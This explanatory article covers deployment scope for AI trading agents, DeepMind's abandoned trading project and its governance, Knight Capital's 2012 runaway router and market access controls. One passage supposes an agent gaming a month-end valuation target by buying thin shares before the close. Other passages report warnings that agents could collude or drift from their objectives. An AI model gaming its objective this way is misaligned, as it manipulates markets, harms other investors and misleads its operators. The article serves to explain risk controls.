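# Deciding how far to deploy capable AI systems in finance and other high-stakes domains

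## What a decision about deployment scope involves

Financial firms use computer programs to study markets, recommend investments, and trade for themselves or their clients. When a firm uses an AI system for this work, someone has to decide its deployment scope, meaning what the system may do, with how much money, in which markets, for whom, how fast and for how long. This is rarely a simple yes-or-no decision, because the same model can draft research notes in one department and send orders to a stock exchange from another, where it can lose much more money much sooner.

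### Three kinds of trading system

In algorithmic trading, a program sends orders according to rules that people wrote in advance. One common kind of program splits a large order into hundreds of small ones over a day, so that the buyer does not push up the price. Machine-learned trading models replace some of the handwritten rules with patterns that a computer estimates from past data. Such a model might use hundreds of facts about each company to forecast next month's return, and a person or another program then turns the forecast into orders.

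Language-model agents are newer. A large language model is trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, and an AI agent connects such a model to tools so that it can choose and carry out a series of actions. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the agent takes in prices and news, retrieves records of its earlier decisions, reasons about what to do, places an order and uses the result in its next decision. The paper reviews 185 studies, including 80 in which researchers let a system issue trades and tracked the results on historical data, in simulation or in live markets. Only 47 of those 80 reported explicit transaction costs.

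An engineer can read the rules of a conventional trading algorithm and list every kind of order it can send. Nobody can read a learned model that way, but a forecasting model still outputs only a number. The scope of an agent with a brokerage account, an email address and the ability to run code is harder to write down, because the agent can combine those tools in ways its operator never listed.

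### The dimensions of scope

| Dimension | Narrow setting | Wide setting |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarise company reports | Run a portfolio |
| Authority to act | Recommend only | Place orders without approval |
| Money at risk | A £10,000 test account | The whole fund |
| Markets | Large listed shares | Any market the agent can reach |
| Users | One trained team | Any customer |
| Speed | One order an hour | Many orders a second |
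| Duration | A two-week trial | Until someone stops it |
| Reversibility | A draft that someone can delete | A completed trade or payment |

The dimensions of scope multiply one another. An agent capped at £10,000 per order can still commit £6 million in a minute if it sends ten orders a second. Reversibility deserves more attention than it tends to get, because a firm can seldom undo a completed trade. It can make the opposite trade, but at the current price and with a second set of transaction costs.

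In *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, Sisodia (2026) proposes deciding how much to delegate to an AI system based on how serious and irreversible the consequences would be and how well someone can independently check the output. Under this scheme, when the consequences are serious and the checks are weak, people make the decision and the system only gathers and organizes material. When the consequences are serious but the checks are strong, the system may prepare the action for a person to approve. The system may act automatically, within limits, only when the action is minor and reversible and fixed checks can verify it. Sisodia drew the scheme from published research and did not test whether firms that follow it do better.

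### One agent at four scopes

A £200 million fund might acquire a language-model agent to follow European shares. At first the agent only writes research and places no trades. It can read 300 company filings overnight, which no analyst can. It can still do harm if it misstates a company's debt and a portfolio manager buys the shares because of its note, but the manager has a chance to catch the mistake before buying.

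Next the managers let it propose orders, which a trader approves or rejects. This gives them time between idea and order, and a written reason for each trade. The weak point is now the trader's attention. At two minutes each, reviewing 40 proposals a day takes 80 minutes, but reviewing 400 takes more than 13 hours. At that volume the trader either delays orders or starts approving them without reading, in which case the fund no longer has a real human check.

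At the third scope, the agent trades alone within fixed limits: £50,000 an order, £2 million a day, listed shares only, and a halt if the day's loss reaches £100,000. This is bounded autonomy, in which a system acts without case-by-case approval but cannot change its own limits. The agent can now respond to news in seconds and trade while the staff sleep. But it can also lose money before anyone has looked, and the limits restrict only what they measure. At £2 million a day, the agent could put £40 million, a fifth of the fund, into a single industry in 20 trading days without breaking any of them. CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), an opinion post on the investment profession's blog, describes this kind of slow build-up and argues that committees should therefore watch how a portfolio changes over time as well as its individual trades.

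Finally, the managers allow the agent to set its own limits. This can help in a crash, when limits that suit a calm market can do damage. If the fund needs to sell £10 million of shares to reduce its risk, a daily cap of £2 million spreads the sale over five days of falling prices, while an agent that can raise the cap can sell at once. But the fund can no longer state its largest possible loss in advance, and it has lost an independent check, because an agent that misjudges the market will misjudge the proper limit for the same reason.

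### Who decides

The developer, which builds the model, chooses whether to release it, to whom, and with which capabilities. The deployer, such as a bank or an asset manager, writes the mandate (the agent's instructions and permissions) and usually puts the model through an internal approval process. A broker or bank whose systems the agent needs can grant or refuse it access. Public authorities set the rules for all of them and can forbid a use.

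Each of these parties sees a different part of the risk and bears a different part of the loss. A developer does not know how large an account its model will run. A deployer knows the size of the account and keeps the profit, but has little reason to count the damage its trading does to other investors. A broker sees only the orders that pass through its own systems, and may have to deal with a customer who disowns them. It is therefore consistent for a developer to sell a model for general use and for a bank to keep it away from customer accounts. In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors the stability of the British financial system, discussed restrictions of this sort. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that some institutions had limited outside automated systems' access to customer accounts, and that the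 committee found liability and compensation for bad automated transactions still unsettled.

The power to refuse access may be considerable. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, argues that an agent cut off from payment networks such as Visa and SWIFT could not act on a meaningful scale, so withdrawing access would work as a kill switch. That holds for networks with few substitutes, but a single broker's refusal restricts an agent much less if the customer can take it to a competitor.

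So far, regulators have mostly applied existing law to AI agents. In a joint statement of 30 October 2026, four British regulators said that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the deploying organisation's legal responsibility, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The news site HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！* reports that Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission wants controls proportionate to a system's permissions and potential impact, and does not require human approval of every action. Under both positions, the firm initially decides how widely to deploy an agent.

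### Error, misuse and misalignment

An agent can do damage within any scope, and the right remedy depends on the cause. Suppose the imaginary agent means to buy £50,000 of a share that costs £2.50, but reads the price as 2.5 pence. It orders two million shares, worth £5 million. This is an error, because the agent pursued the right aim but got a fact wrong. A pre-trade limit would stop the order. This is an automatic check that rejects any order outside set bounds before it reaches the market.

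Any description of a system's scope should list the people who may change the system, because misuse starts with a person. In January 2025 the investment firm Two Sigma settled US Securities and Exchange Commission charges for a total of $90 million, after a researcher had altered live trading models for nearly four years without adequate oversight. The models themselves ran as their altered code specified, and CFA Institute presents the case as one of oversight that failed to keep pace with automation.

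A system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or uses means, that its developer or operator did not intend. Suppose the fund tells the agent to maximise the portfolio's reported value at the end of each month. The agent finds that small purchases of thinly traded shares just before the market closes raise the price at which the fund values its whole holding. Reported value rises and every order stays within the limits, but the fund could never sell the holding at that price. Regulators treat such trading as market manipulation. Nobody asked for it, no component failed, and a check for misread prices would have let every order through.

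In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) warned that agents which respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility, especially if their objectives drift from the original goals or from those of public policy. Jonathan Hall, then an outgoing member of the Financial Policy Committee, argued in a November 2026 speech, as summarised by Legal 500, that "principal-agent misalignment" is not new, because people have always delegated to agents whose interests differ from their own. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a firm knows a good deal about what motivates a human trader, chiefly pay and the fear of dismissal, and much less about what drives a language model's behaviour. Researchers have begun to fill this gap with experiments in simulated markets.

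### What firms allow today

The fullest figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey published on 26 October 2026 by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms. Of the 196 firms that answered, 86% used AI; the detailed results are based on 105 full replies. According to Legal 500, 80% of those 105 firms had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. According to Business Quarter, 46% had agents that take actions within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2%, about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. Firms could evidently report agents at more than one level of autonomy.

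These categories resemble the four scopes above. The restricted actions reported by nearly half of the firms are mostly in coding, internal office work and messages to customers rather than trading. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes in *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) that fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting planned deployments.

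Firms reported on themselves, and those that replied may differ from those that did not. Comparisons with earlier years can also mislead. Sisodia cites the 2024 edition's finding that 2% of AI uses were fully autonomous, but the 2% figure for 2026 is a share of firms, not uses.

Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and 78 of their licensed affiliates in July and August 2026. HK01 reports that 30% used agents in their business and another 25% were running pilots. Some of this work involved trading-related activity, which could mean anything from summarizing market news to placing an order. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report, lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that do not let AI decide trades on its own. Several of these firms run conventional trading algorithms on a large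 scale, so the restriction presumably covers the decision to trade but still allows a machine to send the order.

Company announcements need more careful reading. JPMorgan has said that 200,000 employees joined its internal language-model service within eight months, and Morgan Stanley has described an assistant that searches its research reports. Sisodia treats such statements as evidence of what a bank deployed, but not as independent evidence that it works. Man Group, a large hedge fund manager, confirmed in 2025 that it had deployed AlphaGPT, a system that generates trading ideas, writes the code for them and tests them on past data. The description of AlphaGPT does not include placing orders, which puts it at the first of the four scopes, although CFA Institute cites it in a piece that opens with trades executing at three in the morning while nobody is awake.

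### The case for wider scope and the case for restraint

Supporters of wider scope start from cost and speed. In a global survey described in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*, 73% of industry respondents expected AI to improve operational efficiency by 2030, the most commonly expected benefit. The British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) cites better fraud detection and risk management, and calls wider adoption a strategic imperative for growth and competitiveness. A fraud system that must wait for a person may act after the money has gone. Wider scope could also improve access, since an agent that costs pennies to run could manage the savings of someone with £5,000, whom few human advisers would take on.

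Firms also fear falling behind their rivals. If rival firms' agents respond to news in seconds, a fund that waits for a trader's approval will buy at a worse price, even if every firm in the market would have preferred a slower pace. Human approval is also a less dependable safeguard than it appears. Breeden, whose institution has every reason to be careful, thinks that keeping a human in the loop for all agent actions is unlikely to be realistic.

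Those who favour restraint can reply that the benefit of letting AI trade remains unproven. Zhu and Cai (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* that a fund must turn a forecast into holdings, and the holdings into orders. Its profit is the return on what it actually holds, minus fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, the price movement its own orders cause, losses from delay, and the cost of borrowing. Gains can vanish at each stage. In public research up to August 2026, they found real progress in prediction and text processing, but few audited records of trading with live money. They found no general AI method that stayed profitable across different market conditions after accounting for costs and the size of the investment. They add that connecting an AI system so that it can place orders does not show that it operates safely or invests well.

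The second argument for restraint is that deployment could cause losses to others, which a firm will overlook if it weighs only its own gains and losses. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports Hall's warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. The Financial Policy Committee said that widespread use could also speed up movements of deposits and investments, and leave firms and regulators less time to respond, even where each agent does what its operator intended.

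Dependence on suppliers makes matters worse. According to Legal 500, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that British firms rated most important, and 81% of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and contract terms for these systems. According to 凤凰网, only 24% claimed a deep understanding of such systems. Many firms that expanded deployment would therefore be giving more authority to systems they cannot examine.

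The argument from competition is strongest for research, fraud detection and office work, where a firm can measure the gain and catch most mistakes before they cost much. It is weakest for an agent that picks its own trades, because public evidence does not yet show that a firm without one is giving up profit. But a fund with a profitable agent has good reason to keep it secret, and Zhu and Cai say that their finding does not rule out successful private systems. A firm would learn more about its own agent from a small trial with real money and fixed limits than from the published literature, and it could decide in advance how much to risk. It would still learn little about how the agent behaves with a hundred times the money or in a market full of similar agents.

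## DeepMind's trading project, which was never deployed

A team at DeepMind tried to build an AI system for investing years before anyone connected a language model to a brokerage account. Demis Hassabis and two partners founded DeepMind, a London AI developer, in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014 for about $650 million. DeepMind never deployed the trading system, and published accounts give conflicting reasons. In the same years, Hassabis and Google were negotiating over who should control DeepMind's inventions, and one proposal would have given outsiders a vote.

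### From BlackRock to a team of its own

In December 2015 a group from BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, met Hassabis and other DeepMind executives in London to discuss a joint venture. *Google’s top AI executive seeks the profound over profits and the “prosaic”* (Dastin, 2025), a Reuters investigation, gives the fullest account of what followed. One of Dastin's sources read him notes from the meeting, in which Hassabis called DeepMind "an Apollo programme" that would first solve intelligence and then everything else. The source said talk of markets sounded "grubby" after that.

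The two sides still kept talking, and notes from a later meeting describe a project called DeepTick that would apply AI to trading. DeepMind would presumably have developed the system, and BlackRock would have deployed it, answering to its clients and following its own approval process. But DeepMind decided to continue the research alone, so the project lost the only outside firm with a strong interest in asking how the system would behave with other people's money.

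Joe Fenton, a product manager with a background in physics and corporate finance, ran a team of more than 20 researchers and engineers. According to his LinkedIn profile, the project used large quantities of "noisy real-world data" and aimed to build a product for investment management. The noise made this a very different problem from the board game Go, which had made DeepMind famous when its program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo studied human games and then played itself many millions of times. Because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, a program can generate as much practice as it needs. A trading program has only one market history to learn from, much of which is due to chance, and patterns tend to fade once enough traders act on them. Former employees told Dastin that the complexity of markets proved challenging even for DeepMind's AI.

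One of Dastin's sources said that the system at times outperformed the market in simulations. That is weak evidence, because a system with no skill would also do so at times. Suppose a team tests 20 worthless strategies, each with an even chance of beating the market in any given year. About ten will beat it in the first year, and the chance that at least one beats it five years running is 47%. Dastin's source gave no period, margin or trading costs, and Zhu and Cai found that many paper gains disappear once costs are counted. A good simulation might have justified a small trial with real money, but Dastin describes no such trial. One person told him that the project "fizzled out" and "quietly disappeared".

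The headline of TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Hassabis's biographer, describes Hassabis secretly building a hedge fund inside DeepMind to beat Jim Simons, the founder of the trading firm Renaissance Technologies. A hedge fund invests money, whereas Dastin's sources describe a research team and simulations.

### Two accounts of how it ended

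Mallaby's biography, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), gives a different cause than Dastin's sources do. Mallaby described his research at an event that the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, published as *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*.

| | Reuters, November 2025 | Mallaby's biography, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Why the project ended | Markets proved hard, and Hassabis's attention was elsewhere | DeepMind disbanded it because Google was wary |
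| Who spoke to the author | Unnamed people who knew the project, including former employees | Hassabis, for more than 30 hours, and about 100 other people, for the book as a whole |
| Who did not | Hassabis, whom Alphabet, Google's parent company, declined to make available | Not known for this episode |
| Reason for caution | Former staff may resent a chief executive who neglected their work | Hassabis has reason to prefer a story in which Google stopped it |

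The two accounts differ over who made the decision, but both could be true. A parent company can easily end a project that its subsidiary's chief executive is not defending, and Hassabis may have neglected the project because he knew Google disliked it.

Four people told Dastin that staff were surprised when Hassabis did not make the project a priority. They would have had less reason for surprise if everyone had known that Google was blocking it, though staff seldom hear what a chief executive and the parent company say to each other in private. But Hassabis clearly had some interest in the subject. According to TBPN Digest, the story of Peter Brown, who studied AI under Geoffrey Hinton and then applied it to markets at Renaissance, first caught his attention in conversation with Mallaby. Reuters reported in 2026 that Hassabis's allies at Google have also rejected the idea that he gave the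 business too little attention. And he did not get the biography he wanted, since Mallaby says that he disliked the chapter about his attempts to leave Google.

Dastin is probably the more reliable source on the state of the research, because people who worked at DeepMind described it to him. Mallaby had better access to the discussions between Hassabis and Google. Neither provides a written decision. Google declined to comment on the project beyond saying that its teams constantly evaluate and prioritise their work.

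Google may have been wary because it feared regulators, bad publicity or trading losses. It may also have had a commercial motive. British filings show that all of DeepMind's revenue in the five years to 2024, more than $7.8 billion, came from other parts of Google. Trading profits would have given DeepMind an outside income at a time when its founders wanted to leave. The commercial motive is conjecture, but it fits the known facts about as well as a concern for safety does.

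Neither account describes a safety review like those AI developers now carry out before a major release, and nobody has reported a test for market manipulation, a proposed loss limit or conditions for live trading. The project therefore cannot serve as a precedent for holding back a trading system because it was dangerous, since DeepMind's system may not have worked well enough. Because nobody has published the reason it was never deployed, a later team with the same idea cannot tell whether it needs better data, stricter limits or a more willing parent company.

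### The safety board and the talks with Google

DeepMind's founders had tried to settle who would control its technology when they sold the company in 2014. The terms of the sale ruled out weapons applications and provided for an independent committee, the ethics and safety board, to oversee the deployment of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people in all areas. The public learned of the board only through a leak. Hurn (2017) reported in The Guardian that, three years later, DeepMind still refused to say who sat on it or whether it had ever met. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who writes about the long-term risks of AI, defended the silence. He told the newspaper that a body concerned with distant problems should above all do its work well, and that he knew of no other small company that had set up a check on how its buyer would use its inventions.

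According to Mallaby, the board met in 2015 at SpaceX, the rocket company of Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind before the sale. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans at the meeting. Before the end of the year, Musk had helped found OpenAI, a rival developer that Hoffman also backed. Hassabis felt that they had used what they heard to double-cross him. Both men were independent of Google, but they had their own interests in AI.

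Hassabis also wanted to free DeepMind from Google's direct control. When Google reorganised under Alphabet in 2015, he asked for DeepMind to become a separate company within the group, as the self-driving car unit Waymo soon did. Senior executives, including Ruth Porat, now Alphabet's president, refused. They argued that AI was too strategically important to let go, and that DeepMind, unlike Waymo, had only one customer, Google.

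The talks went on for years. One proposal would have placed DeepMind under a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. At a retreat in Scotland in 2017, Hassabis and other leaders told staff that they planned to break away. The founders also sought a legal structure that nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal revealed this in a May 2021 report, which Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes.

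By then the founders had lost their negotiations with Google. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks were over, and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. The Verge identified the board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the company had explored various structures over the years and still had "operational autonomy". In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. Alba and Love (2023) presented the merger as an attempt to keep up with rivals in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*. Hassabis led the combined unit until August 2026, when he became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*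 (2026).

### What a nine-member board could have decided

The board's powers would have depended on its charter, but if a simple majority of five could decide, neither DeepMind nor Alphabet could have won with its own three votes. Whenever the two disagreed and each voted as a bloc, the side that persuaded two of the three independent members would have won. On the body that Google set up instead, Google's executives could settle any question among themselves.

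Most decisions about deployment do not need such a board. Alphabet's management could already cancel a trading project, cap the money at risk, or insist on another year of tests. But it cannot reliably keep to a restriction once that becomes expensive. According to TBPN Digest, Google held back working chatbots in 2022 because it feared that false answers would damage its reputation for reliable information. It changed course after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That may have been the right choice, since Hassabis later admitted to Mallaby that the public tolerated errors far better than Google had expected. But the executives who had imposed the restriction were also the ones under pressure to lift it. A board with a binding vote could have required them to persuade at least two outsiders first.

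For a trading system, the independent members would have mattered most on questions where Google stood to gain at someone else's expense. Google handles searches and email for a large part of the world, and could in principle learn before investors did that a retailer's sales were falling. Executives who expect to share in the profits are poorly placed to decide whether a trading system may use such information. An independent member with no stake in the profits could have demanded a ban on using customer data, or a small trial with fixed limits before any expansion.

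The board would have had much less power to start a project than to stop one. If Google's wariness did end the trading project, DeepMind and the independent members could in theory have outvoted Alphabet six to three and approved a trial. But the trial would still have needed trading capital and computers, and Google, which was paying for DeepMind's research, could have accepted the decision and declined to fund it. If the Reuters account is right, the board would have had nothing to decide, because the project faded before anyone asked for permission to trade.

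Outside members may know little about markets, and the SpaceX meeting suggests that they may also become competitors. A company can also get rid of them. Afifi-Sabet reported in *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* that Google closed an outside council on AI ethics in 2019, about a week after announcing it, and said it would find other ways to get outside opinions. The DeepMind proposal would have needed a safeguard against this, such as a rule that Alphabet could not dismiss the independent members or dissolve the board on its own.

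The negotiators had little research to guide them on such points. In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, Schuett found only limited work on the practical design of these boards and no discussion of how design choices might reduce the risks from AI. For a trading system, one of the most important choices would be when the board first hears of a project. If managers bring it only the systems they already want to launch, the board can block a bad launch but will never see a project like DeepMind's, which ended before that stage.

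## Knight Capital and the limits placed on automated trading

Unlike DeepMind's trading system, which never reached a market, Knight Capital's program was trading live when it went out of control on 1 August 2012. Knight, a New Jersey broker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares at the time. For about 45 minutes the program made trades that nobody had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The program used no machine learning and followed only rules that people had written.

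The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### A software update that missed one server

The program was a router called SMARS. It split each customer order, which Knight called a parent order, into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a programme for retail investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code for the router so that its customers could take part.

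Knight intended the new code to replace an old function called Power Peg. The firm had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers, where an order could still trigger it. The programmers also reused Power Peg's flag, a setting that determined which code the router ran for a given order. Power Peg had originally relied on a counter to stop the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the router's code and never retested Power Peg, so nothing in the function would stop the child orders if it were triggered again.

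Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The gradual installation gave little protection, presumably because orders using the new flag did not arrive until the exchange's programme opened. By then Knight believed all eight servers were ready.

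At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending e-mails to a group of staff. The e-mails referred to the router and listed the error as "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg. It received 212 parent orders and sent millions of child orders, which led to about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's systems had recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

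Staff tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This made matters worse, because orders arriving at those servers now triggered Power Peg too.

Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. In 74 others, it had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares, which it did not own and would have to buy later. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

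### Limits that could not stop an order

Knight had a $2 million limit on the internal account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. Its positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute. At that pace, a working limit would have stopped the router in less than a second.

Senior staff saw the account growing soon after the market opened. Their monitoring tool showed positions only after trades were made, fell behind when trading was heavy, and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. Because the account also held shares from other sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new positions were coming from. One of Knight's trading groups had a control that automatically shut down some of its strategies if their losses grew too large, but the router had no such control.

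Knight meant the router to fill customers' orders, but the router could do anything that the code on its servers and the checks between it and the exchanges allowed. That code included a function the firm had abandoned nine years earlier, and the router could do far more than anyone at Knight had approved. A language model in the same position could produce a bad order in more ways. But the same checks on price, quantity or total exposure work for both, because they do not depend on how a system arrived at an order.

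### The controls, from approval to annual review

Knight failed even though rules on market access were already in place. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) had introduced Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or that give customers such access. Its first requirements took effect in July 2011. The EU's main rules for firms that trade by algorithm are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6. Britain kept its own version when it left the EU.

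The American market access rule may soon change slightly. In June 2026 the SEC proposed repealing some other trading rules and adjusting this one to match, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

Under RTS 6, a person designated by senior management must authorise a new trading algorithm or a substantial update before launch. The firm must test the algorithm away from its live systems and record who made each material change, who approved it and when. It must also set advance limits on the number of securities the algorithm trades and venues it uses, the price, value and number of its orders, and its positions. The regulation calls this controlled deployment, and its preamble says firms should start with cautious limits and closer monitoring. An AI agent might start with the shares of five companies, one exchange and a total of $100,000, with these limits raised only after its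 live orders match what the tests predicted.

These testing and approval duties cover only algorithms that lead to order execution. According to the preamble, a system that picks investments is exempt if people then carry out the trades by hand. An agent that only writes research is therefore exempt, but one whose proposals a trader approves with one click probably is not, because a machine then sends the order.

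**Checks on each order.** The market access rule requires pre-trade limits on the price and size of each order. If a share trades at $20, a price check might reject any offer to buy it above $21. Knight's router blocked orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market price, but this check did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as all 212 had. A size check would not have helped much either, since the average trade was only about 100 shares.

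**Checks on many orders together.** A runaway program may send thousands of orders that each look normal, so the rule also requires controls that catch duplicates and errors over a short period. A message-rate limit helps by counting the orders, changes and cancellations a system sends each second and blocking any above a set number. Another useful control compares the orders leaving a router with those entering it. At Knight, it would have shown millions of orders going out for 212 coming in.

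The broker must set credit and capital thresholds that cap exposure for each customer and for itself, and block any order that would exceed them. Exposure must include orders still waiting to trade as well as shares already held. Knight had position limits for some trading groups, but those limits left out waiting orders, and no automatic control enforced a limit for the whole firm.

RTS 6 requires a firm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so it can stop one without stopping everything. A kill switch cannot undo completed trades, and someone has to decide to use it. Knight had no procedures for when its technicians should disconnect a faulty system from the market.

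**Changes and annual review.** RTS 6 requires a designated person to review any material change to live trading systems beforehand, and more thoroughly the larger the change. Once a year, the firm's risk managers must write a report on its algorithms and controls for senior management to approve. The firm must also test whether its systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. In the United States, the broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

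Knight also reviewed its controls, but staff mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, one of its trading desks had lost nearly $7.5 million because it kept using test data after a weekend exercise. Knight fixed that problem but did not check whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. In March 2012, the chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, but did not certify that its controls actually complied.

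Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was much smaller than the trading loss, which had already given every broker a strong reason to improve its controls.

Many of the same weaknesses persist. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists failings its examiners have found. Some firms set thresholds too loose for their business, or exclude certain types of order from their price checks. Others rely on several separate control systems without adding up the results, or use a supplier's controls without understanding how they work.

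FINRA also distinguishes hard blocks, which stop an order outright, from soft blocks, which hold it until an employee decides whether to release it. Soft blocks suit unusual but legitimate trades. They would do little against a system that produces hundreds of suspect orders a minute, because no employee could review that many.

### How much a runaway system can buy

A firm can work out in advance how much a faulty system could buy or sell before someone stops it. Gross exposure adds together everything the system has bought and everything it has sold short. Without a cap, it is at most:

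order rate × order size × time needed to stop

Suppose an agent sends 100 orders a minute, each worth $50,000, and staff take ten minutes to notice the problem, find someone with the authority to act, and shut the system down. If every order trades in full, gross exposure reaches 100 × $50,000 × 10, or $50 million.

The firm could bring the maximum down to $5 million in several ways:

| Control | Orders a minute | Value of each order | Minutes to stop | Maximum gross exposure |
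|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $50,000 | 10 | $50 million |
| Faster shutdown | 100 | $50,000 | 1 | $5 million |
| Smaller orders | 100 | $5,000 | 10 | $5 million |
| Lower order rate | 10 | $50,000 | 10 | $5 million |
| Hard cap of $5 million | 100 | $50,000 | 10 | $5 million |

Only the hard cap does not depend on how quickly staff respond. It blocks the agent after 100 orders, which takes one minute. With the other three controls, the maximum doubles if staff take twice as long as expected. Staff at Knight took 45 minutes, while senior people watched the positions grow.

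Knight lost about 7% of its $6.65 billion gross position. At that rate, the agent would lose about $3.5 million without a cap and $350,000 with one. The actual percentage would depend on the shares and how quickly the firm had to sell them.

The cap also has to measure the gross position. Knight's purchases exceeded its short sales by only about $350 million, so a cap on the difference between them would have measured about a twentieth of the gross position. The cap also has to count each order as soon as the agent sends it. If the example agent's cap counts only completed trades, and reports of those trades arrive 30 seconds late, the agent can send another 50 orders after it should have stopped, bringing its exposure to $7.5 million.

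When a false alarm triggers a hard cap, some of the harm falls on customers. At a firm the size of Knight, thousands of genuine orders could be left waiting. This is a good reason to give each system its own cap, as well as a higher one for the whole firm, so that blocking one router does not stop the others.

### What a cap misses

A cap limits the amount at risk but does not check the purpose of a trade. The imaginary fund's agent, which bought shares just before the close to inflate their reported value, could have done so with far less than $5 million. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to monitor their trading for signs of manipulation, but the alerts may arrive as late as the following day.

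A cap may also fail to limit total exposure if it applies to each account separately. If one agent runs ten accounts, each capped at $5 million, the total can return to $50 million. The market access rule addresses this by requiring limits for each customer and for the broker as a whole. But a customer may spread the accounts over ten brokers, none of which can see the total. And if thousands of unrelated customers use similar agents, their combined trading may move the market even if every account stays within its limits.

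If a cap measures only the customer's own money, borrowing lets the customer hold positions worth far more than the cap. A fund with $5 million of its own and $45 million from a lender can hold $50 million of shares, and a 10% fall in their price wipes out the whole $5 million. Futures contracts have a similar effect, since a small deposit can control a much larger position. A cap on the full value of positions would limit both.

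A limit's effectiveness also depends on the people who can change it. FINRA found that some firms lacked adequate procedures for raising thresholds during the day or for making sure that temporary increases ended. A broker may have a good reason to raise a customer's limit for one large trade, but if nobody lowers it afterward, a faulty program can later trade up to the higher limit.

### Four trading agents and a disabled stop-loss

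An AI trading company had a related problem in August 2026. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) examines whether four AI agents, which traded mostly cryptocurrencies, kept to their risk rules between 12 February and 27 August. They opened and closed 2,627 positions, 82% of them simulated at live market prices. The other 483, all from 21 July onwards, involved real orders on the trading platform Hyperliquid.

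In this system, a model chose what to trade, in which direction, and at what price to exit a losing position. A separate program, the execution engine, placed the trades and closed losing positions at the chosen price, which is called a stop-loss. The arrangement worked well overall. Measured by size, 97.5% of the agents' losses fell within the stop-loss levels they had set, and no agent took larger risks after losing.

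From 13 to 25 August the engine could not carry out stop-losses or take profits at the target price, because staff had changed a configuration setting while moving the system to new infrastructure. The agents had no part in the change. Bitcoin rose by more than 7% on two of those days, which could have been very expensive for any agent betting on a fall. The most active agent traded throughout the study, so it was presumably still opening positions that the engine could not close at a loss limit.

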